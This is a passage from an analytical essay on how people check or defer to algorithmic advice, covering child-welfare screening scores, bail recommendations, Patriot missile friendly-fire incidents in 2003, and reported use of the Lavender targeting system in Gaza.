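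For some time the program wrongly read certain entries in those records as zero, so some of the scores were wrong, mostly by a little. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score screeners saw and what they did.

| Type of case | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the program | 58% |
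| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the program | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score on screen 11 to 15, and right or too high | about 30% |
| Score on screen 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that screeners paid attention to the program. But they declined a third of the cases it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a case with a middling score when the score should have been higher.

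Screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing the fault. A screener who listened to the call, read the records and formed her own view would investigate fewer of the wrongly labelled families because their records were less alarming. The figures are good evidence that screeners used independent judgement, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a faulty score. Among cases that truly belonged in the mandatory range, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. If a low score did not make them less likely to investigate these cases, it is unclear how a high one led them to investigate more. There may have been too few badly scored cases to detect the effect.

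Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except in the top band. When the program missed a family's history with child services, screeners could still find it in the records, which may partly explain the difference.

The results of later visits suggest that screeners were often right to override low scores. Among families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to no services fell from 63% before the program to 56% after it. Nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners declined, so these figures cannot show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

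Professionals do not always resist wrong advice this well. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used mistakes in calculating recommended sentences to test whether the recommendations affected judges. They did, whether the mistake made the recommended sentence too long or too short. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in Maryland tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly long.

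### Which advice people reject

People may also follow advice selectively, taking it when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this "selective adherence" in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, though participants may have trusted both sources too much. In the second of three experiments, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

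Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, which used civil servants. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the best evidence for selective adherence still comes from an experiment with ordinary citizens.

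Albright studied real decisions by Kentucky judges and found that they overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendation more often, so the racial gap had more than one cause. A judge who overrode the recommendation may have known something about the defendant that the score left out or may have acted on a stereotype, and the override rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

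*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that the judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention will appear to follow the tool, even though the score did not determine the decision.

Algorithm aversion is a more general reason why people reject advice. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes relied more on human judgement. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people can keep preferring human judgement even when the evidence shows the algorithm is more accurate. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over its output. But Logg, Minson and Moore argue in *Algorithm appreciation*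 (2019) that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They cite experiments by Dijkstra in which participants agreed more with an argument if they thought it came from a computer system, even after seeing the system err.

This conflict may arise partly because the studies examine different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the truth already exists and a person could in principle find it, as a pilot can read a gauge to find out whether an engine is on fire. Most research on aversion concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will return to court, which a judge can't look up. Even an excellent predictor will often be wrong about individuals, so its users have many chances to lose faith in it.

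### Whether overriding helped

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges in an American city improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations when they overrode them. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to estimate it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

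Random overrides do harm if the tool predicts risk better than chance. Suppose 10% of the defendants a tool would release would commit a crime or miss court if freed, compared with 30% of those it would detain. A judge picks 100 people at random from each group and swaps them. Jailing the first hundred prevents about 10 failures, and releasing the second hundred causes about 30. The jail is just as full, and there are about 20 more failures. Her swaps help only if the people she releases against the tool's advice are less risky than the people she detains against it. In the checking formula, f is the chance that a check overturns good advice, and it was apparently too high for most of the judges.

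How often people override a tool therefore doesn't show whether they are right to do so, and a low rate doesn't prove that they trust it blindly. The judges in this study and the screeners in Allegheny County all overrode scores, but only the screeners' overrides seem to have been well chosen on the whole, and we can judge those only where an investigation followed. A court that wanted to leave overrides to the 10% of judges who make them well would have to record outcomes for each judge, and it still wouldn't know what the defendants it never released would have done if freed.

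The result also doesn't show that Kentucky's judges were wrong, because a recommendation depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on a prediction. Kentucky recommended release for every score below 14, but Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already releasing people without money bail. A judge could therefore have believed every prediction and still required money bail from a defendant with 10 points, because she was less willing than the legislature to take the risk. She could use rearrest data to estimate the risk, but not to determine whether she or the legislature should decide how much of it the public should bear. The same applies at the hotline, where screeners have to consider more than risk.

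### What made disagreement possible

The time available helps to explain what the hotline screeners did, but not what the Kentucky judges did. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners could inspect the original records. The judges had a few minutes on the phone, but they had to decide each case anyway, and overriding the advice added only a few words to the call.

Both groups also had information that did not come from the score. The judge heard about the arrest, and the screener heard the allegation itself. Such information cannot be enough by itself, because Polish clerks interviewed the people they profiled but lacked the standing to use what they learned safely. Judges could depart from the bail recommendation without anyone's permission. Allegheny's screeners sometimes did need permission, but they had learned to judge calls before the program existed. De-Arteaga and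 colleagues ask whether people who join later, and have always worked with a score, will be able to do the same.

Fear of being blamed for a visible mistake can lead people to reject a recommendation or to follow it. It probably helps explain why Kentucky's judges so often rejected advice to be lenient, and it also gives judges a reason to follow advice to be harsh. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who committed crimes or missed court changed little.

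## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the soldiers who operated Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, had less room to reject a recommendation than Kentucky's judges, who could do so without putting themselves in danger. Early in the war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires interceptor missiles at threats. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to let the computer fire by itself. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official guidance had made automatic firing the default.

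Much of the story comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. In 1992 he had argued against relying on automatic fire, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. Official reports support much of what he says, but the sequence of events in the F-18 case rests largely on his account.

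### Logic built for nuclear war

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a consent arrangement, the computer picks out and ranks threats but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, a veto arrangement, it fires unless an operator stops it. A battery in automatic mode is therefore not a decision aid, because the computer can launch a missile without anyone accepting its classification. People chose the mode, but in 2003 they had largely stopped treating it as a choice.

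An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles that was briefly deployed in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. That made sense at the edge of space during a nuclear attack, because almost everything on the radar would be hostile, as Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* points out, and letting one warhead through could kill millions of people. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

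Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies suggested it was unsuitable against aircraft because the computer's rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. So the Army initially told crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

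### How the exception became normal

The Army had a good reason to begin using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and intercepting them was too fast and complicated for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic to engage them. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to trust the automatic mode more than it should have.

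The 1991 record was weaker than this confidence implied. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding describes a software timing error that stopped one battery from intercepting a Scud, which then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that the computer could recognise real missiles. To learn how often it mistook an aircraft for a missile, the Army needed to study the close calls.

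Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had also warned that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach crews about it. Ding cites evidence that the tests had identified the mistake that later destroyed the Tornado, confusing an aircraft with a missile that homes in on radar. After 1991, the Army also reduced its crews' training and the experience it required of them.

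Hawley writes that Patriot moved to automatic control "by degrees" as the Army upgraded it to deal with faster and more varied threats. The 2002 guidance correctly explained why speed mattered against ballistic missiles, but a default adopted for those missiles can remain in force when most of the objects on the radar are something else.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq in 2003. Over 30 days, crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of coalition aircraft amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. If the computer had mistaken one sortie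 in 4,600 for a missile, it would have produced as many false targets as real ones. The same error rate would hardly have mattered in the nuclear attack that Safeguard was designed for.

The default also had benefits. The board judged that eight of the nine interceptions had succeeded and the ninth probably had, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths.

### The Tornado

The first shootdown happened in the early hours of 23 March, local time, as a Tornado with a crew of two returned to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The description was very broad because it was based on such missiles from all over the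 world rather than on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

The crew then checked the aircraft's identity electronically. Military aircraft carry equipment called IFF ("identification friend or foe") that answers a coded radio signal, but the Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

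The crew had about a minute to decide. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of nearby air traffic. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

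The inquiry described the crew as "fully trained", but their training had focused on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have gone against that training, and could have killed them if the missile had been real.

Accounts differ on whether the computer or the crew fired. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, a battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Crews may have been able to choose a mode for each type of threat, since Hawley describes the batteries in the F-18 case as in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If so, a battery could have been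 set to fire automatically at a Scud but to wait for approval before firing at an anti-radiation missile. The British account of the crew's decision is the most detailed, and it indicates that the battery that shot down the Tornado needed the crew's approval to fire.

It is less clear that the crew showed automation bias, because they had very little contrary information. Their one check was the IFF signal, and the Tornado's failure to answer added nothing new, because the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. An independent check would have needed the unencrypted code, a view of nearby air traffic, or a few more seconds of watching the flight path.

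Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. No one was hurt. Ding includes this in his count of three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, while Hawley counts only the two aircraft that Patriot shot down.

### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They left the computers in automatic mode, because semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles, and ordered crews to put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track targets and prepare to engage them, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

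About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. Ding describes how this could happen when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either did not know that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot what that meant in the stress of the moment. As soon as a launcher was ready, the computer fired.

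There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. But Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, carries its own radar seeker to find the target as it gets close. The seeker found the F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The table shows why the order was so dangerous. It assumes that the computer has already identified a target.

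| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Nothing fires until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, someone still has to authorise the shot after the launchers are readied, whereas in automatic mode the battery can then fire without further authorisation. A battery on standby holds its fire in either mode, so the tactical director could not tell from the batteries' behaviour which mode they were in.

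The added step failed as a second check because it never required anyone to judge whether the track was a real missile. It only required someone to change the state of the launchers, which they could do without intending to fire. Similarly, if a licensing office's software issued a licence whenever an official opened a file, an official who opened one to decide whether to grant the licence would grant it by doing so.

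An operator could still have stopped the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so after the launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley thinks the board's conclusion was hindsight. To stop the missile, the director would have had to realise within moments that his order had launched it and that the target was false.

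### Whether to blame crews, software or commanders

Hawley's explanation begins with trust and training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training of Patriot crews for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The British described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, which is compatible with the board's criticism because the crew could have met the Army's standard even if it was too low. Hawley does not mainly blame the crews, who he thinks did what the Army had taught them. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to people, without checking whether people could do it.

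Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, emphasises how the Army bought and developed the software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system. Soldiers try it near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Ding argues that this is why known faults remained in Patriot for years. For example, IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

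The British inquiry partly supports him. More experience would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF or given the battery a better view of the sky. But the inquiry also found that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited. The missing IFF reply is also hard to attribute to Patriot's software, since the battery's equipment for sending the encrypted signal was working and the fault was in the aircraft. The clearest software problem was the overly broad description of an anti-radiation missile. Soldiers who knew which weapons Iraq had could have helped developers narrow it.

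In the F-18 case, the tactical director mainly needed to remember which mode the batteries were in. Better training might have helped him, and so might an on-screen warning that readying the launchers would fire a missile. Hawley also criticises the waterfall model, and Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work, so they disagree mostly about which cause matters more.

Kahn and colleagues stress the influence of the organisation, comparing Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy system that also tracks threats and fires missiles at them. With either system, people can identify targets themselves, have the computer identify targets for a person to engage, or let the computer fire unless someone stops it. The Army made automatic engagement its default, while the Navy preferred people to decide. Several sailors work on identifying each radar track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. Since the two systems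 have similar capabilities, this difference must come largely from the services' choices.

It is harder to show that the Navy's choice was safer. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation. Ding's evidence suggests that the crew may have misread the information without distrusting it. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare altitude readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would have done this for them.

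Some of the evidence for the Navy's caution also dates from after the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty, a lesson the Navy may have learned from the disaster. The manual also advised that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A Navy crew following that advice might have fired at the Tornado too. The Navy had left more of the decision to people, but when they lacked time and information, its default was still to treat the aircraft as hostile.

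### What the Army changed

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Requiring consent was strict enough to prevent another launch like the one that hit the F-18, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

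Some units routinely kept their launchers on standby. The Army later provided a better way to prevent automatic launches, a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. A crew can therefore prepare to fire without also giving permission, which the standby arrangement did not allow.

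The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now encouraged trainees to question the computer's classifications and showed them how. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

He was much less satisfied with the training as a whole. His team and the Army's air defence school demonstrated a course built around practising difficult cases, with good results. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened training substantially. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient, although research suggested that reaching even a basic professional level takes several years.

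Training may not solve the problem. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to do so reliably. He also writes that military officials have been content to say a system was under human control when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode.

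Even so, he does not want the Army to give up automatic mode. If an enemy fired many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and people could die because the operators distrusted the computer. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. In 2017 he did not think they had learned this yet. When the Army tested new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when the test did not follow its script.

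## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and after

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed that a missile was coming at them. An Israeli intelligence officer who approved targets during the war in Gaza described pressure from his superiors instead. He said they shouted for more names while he spent about 20 seconds on each one that a program called Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denies that it approves targets this way, and most of the public evidence that it does comes from anonymous officers.

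*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI tools for choosing targets.

### From a few dozen names to 37,000

In earlier wars, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants whom its rules allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and find out when he was there. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen names. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

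According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It rated almost everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. A book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists the kind of characteristics that could raise a rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. The army chose a cut-off, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. The list of potential targets peaked at about 37,000 people.

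A related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, write that it produced 200 possible targets during the fighting of May 2021, doing in seconds what would once have taken many analysts weeks. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and the military said AI was helping to select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

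For roughly the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Then intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program had been right about 90% of them. The officers said the army gave blanket approval to adopt the lists because of that result. Nobody had to find out why the program had marked a person or look at the underlying intelligence.

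The officer's only remaining check was to confirm that the person was male, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". The army still had to consider the likely harm to civilians before it struck. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", then alerted officers when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house.

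The licensing official came to accept her software's marks out of habit, but according to this account, the Israeli army deliberately turned advice into a default rule after a test.

| Claim | Who makes it | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | It denies that such a kill list existed |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Officers, citing the army's own sample | Its published reply gives no error rate |
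| Officers could adopt the lists without examining the intelligence | Several officers | Its directives require an independent examination |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One officer, B. | As above |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers | It assesses each target individually |

Other publications add limited confirmation. Fortune (2024) reported the findings the next day, and +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the Guardian, so these stories rely on the same six people. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used by the Israeli military, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. Its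 author at first thought the Gospel played only a limited part in targeting, but later reporting on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions, and he came to think the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### What 90% accuracy would mean

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. With 300 names in the sample, chance alone would leave the true error rate anywhere between about 7% and 13%.

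The cut-off creates a larger uncertainty. B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings, and that the program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A test of names above one cut-off is weak evidence about the names just below it. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original cut-off and 10% are wrongly marked. If the army then lowers the cut-off and adds 17,000 people, of whom 30% are wrongly marked, the list has 7,100 wrong names, or 19%, but people may still quote the 10% from the original test.

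It is also unclear what the staff counted as an error. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. The two differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

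Checking the person's sex could do little to catch these errors. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. All of them would pass the check. If a tenth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, an officer who correctly identified the sex of every voice would remove 370 names and approve the other 3,330.

A fuller check would have taken more time, though perhaps less than the size of the list suggests. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Fifty analysts working 12-hour days could do the longer check in about a month. If it had caught 70% of the errors, it would have removed about 2,600 people from the list, or one for roughly every seven hours of work. These figures are only illustrative, because the list kept changing, the army did not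 strike everyone on it, and half an hour may be too little time to establish who was carrying a phone.

### The military's reply and the later stages of review

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, published its full reply to the Guardian. In it, the IDF describes the "system" as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, and says the output is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must examine each case independently, and commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians for each target. It also rejects outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

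Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. A unit under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires, and the reply does not address how long analysts actually spent. But the two accounts conflict on what the software does. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, who described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the unit had used the system in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. This is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses AI to identify militants. The lecture does not prove that this system was Lavender, or that anyone later stopped checking its output, and the speaker stressed that people make the final decision.

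Mimran and Dahan, two Israeli legal researchers, offer a different defence. They write that the process Abraham describes is "a very preliminary one", and that the name then goes to a target room, where lawyers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the proposed target and sometimes reject it. Mimran and Dahan still call the account of 20-second checks alarming if accurate, and think commanders will find it hard to avoid automation bias in intense fighting.

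The protection a target room gives depends on which questions its members re-examine. Mimran and Dahan say the members verify the facts as well as the law. If they did so for every name, an intelligence officer's hasty approval would matter much less. But a lawyer might accept that the man in the house belongs to Hamas and assess only whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Even if she does this carefully, she could approve an attack on someone misidentified because he was carrying his brother's phone.

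Two of Abraham's sources said the army also applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths instead of weighing each case. One said it allowed up to 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks, and the other said up to 15. B. said the number fell to five after about a week and later rose again. A fixed limit saves time, as an adopted list does, because nobody has to decide whether attacking a particular man justifies the harm to civilians. The military replied that it never makes such assessments by category.

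### What the pace of the strikes can show

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to test the competing accounts against the military's announcements. Israel said it had dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or about 36 targets an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other work and lawyers who had not yet reported for duty, Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. He found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that rate.

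On those figures, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, far longer than 20 seconds. That might be plenty for a rocket launcher that analysts had watched for months, but much too little for a block of flats. The 100 hours also ended more than a week before the date Abraham gives for the army's approval of the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The pace of the early strikes is evidence of general haste, but it cannot confirm B.'s account of his own work.

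Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target, since commanders learn the rules and can apply them themselves. Elliott thought the army should have made a formal collateral damage estimate before each strike, but Cox said this is a procedure for planned attacks and that skipping it does not by itself break the law. He also rejected Elliott's view that a "firewall" should separate the staff who identify targets from those who plan the strikes, because he thought the two groups work better together. His broadest complaint was that Elliott had based an accusation of war crimes on conjecture and on unnamed sources whose reliability he could not judge.

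Cox is right that a ratio of lawyers to targets cannot show that a particular strike was unlawful. But Elliott replied, with good reason, that Israel's defenders themselves rely on legal review. If many targets never reached a lawyer, Mimran and Dahan's target room did not safeguard all of them. Elliott added that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza during those first days, so most targets other than active rocket sites could have waited for a fuller examination. Cox's own experience also shows the value of careful review. He had reviewed thousands of target files, often found problems that a less specialised reader would have missed, and several times prevented a strike that he was sure would have killed civilians.

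Elliott proposes that the accounts differ because the military describes how it designed its tools, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks. This fits the history of other decision aids but remains a hypothesis, and it doesn't resolve the disagreement over whether Lavender makes predictions about people.

### Bias, or permission not to check

Some writers treat Lavender as a case of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Downey's *The alibi of AI* (2025) as an example of this view, but disagree with it. They don't count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias, so they call the killings "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the tool to the extent that the officers had no time to verify a name or to act on what they found.

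Their argument depends on whether time was short, and B.'s account leaves that open. Checking sixty names for 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. If other urgent work filled the rest of his shift, he was short of time; otherwise, he could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in ten hours. He said that he had "zero added value", which suggests that he found the short check pointless, but not that a longer one was impossible.

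B. says clearly that nobody required a longer check. Officers had checked more thoroughly at first, but the army then told them they didn't have to. His case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, even if he had time to check for longer. He was following the procedure, unlike some of the students in Skitka's simulator, who failed to verify when ordered to.

Trust in the machine still played some part. B. said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". This may not have been overtrust, since he knew the reported error rate and a grieving soldier might well have done worse. Overtrust better describes relying on the 90% figure after the army had lowered the cut-off, and the people who set the cut-off were the most likely to make that mistake.

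Who is responsible depends on the diagnosis. If this was weak automation bias, B. and his colleagues were negligent in not consulting the evidence. If the army removed the check and demanded more targets, the main responsibility lies with whoever approved the policy. International law also places responsibility on those who plan an attack, who must do everything "feasible" to verify the target, as Mimran and Dahan note. They accept that rapid target generation with little time for review may fall short of this. A commander who sets the pace of the strikes can hardly use that pace to excuse a failure to check.

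Commanders do not fully control the pace of a war. An army under rocket fire, for example, may have minutes to hit a launcher. There is much less reason to rush a strike on a junior militant asleep at home. One of Abraham's sources defended the haste by saying that someone so unimportant wasn't worth the manpower and time, so the army should accept the errors and the civilian deaths. But it is hard to see how the army could justify bombing a house with a man's family in it if he is too unimportant for half an hour of an analyst's time.

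Even if the policy was to blame, some people below the commanders were also responsible. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision to make at his level. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing ethical danger of military AI is that commanders will use it as an excuse to give up their responsibility for judgement. People at several ranks could have used Lavender this way. The officer could cite the army's approval, the army could cite the sample, and a lawyer in the target room could cite the officer's earlier approval of the name.

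The remedies differ as well. Jovchevski and colleagues propose countering overtrust with design features that slow people down, such as prompts to reflect and warnings that a particular recommendation may be unreliable. A warning that a phone had recently changed hands would have addressed what B. called the most common mistake. But they recommend these features only for work without severe time pressure, and a warning is of little use to an officer who has no time to investigate it and is not required to.

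If the policy was at fault, the army would have to change it. It could send analysts only as many names each day as they can properly examine, repeat the sample check whenever it moves the cut-off, and count how many approved names a second analyst would reject. All of these would reduce the number of strikes. B.'s superiors wanted more strikes, so better training for B. probably would not have changed much.

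### Iran and the spread of faster targeting

*When No One Really Pressed the Button*, an opinion column of 20 March 2026, mentions recent reports of AI in "dynamic targeting" in the war with Iran. This secondhand mention cannot establish which tool a military used, what it recommended or how long anyone spent checking. On that evidence, AI's role in the strikes is an allegation, less detailed than the officers' claims about Lavender.

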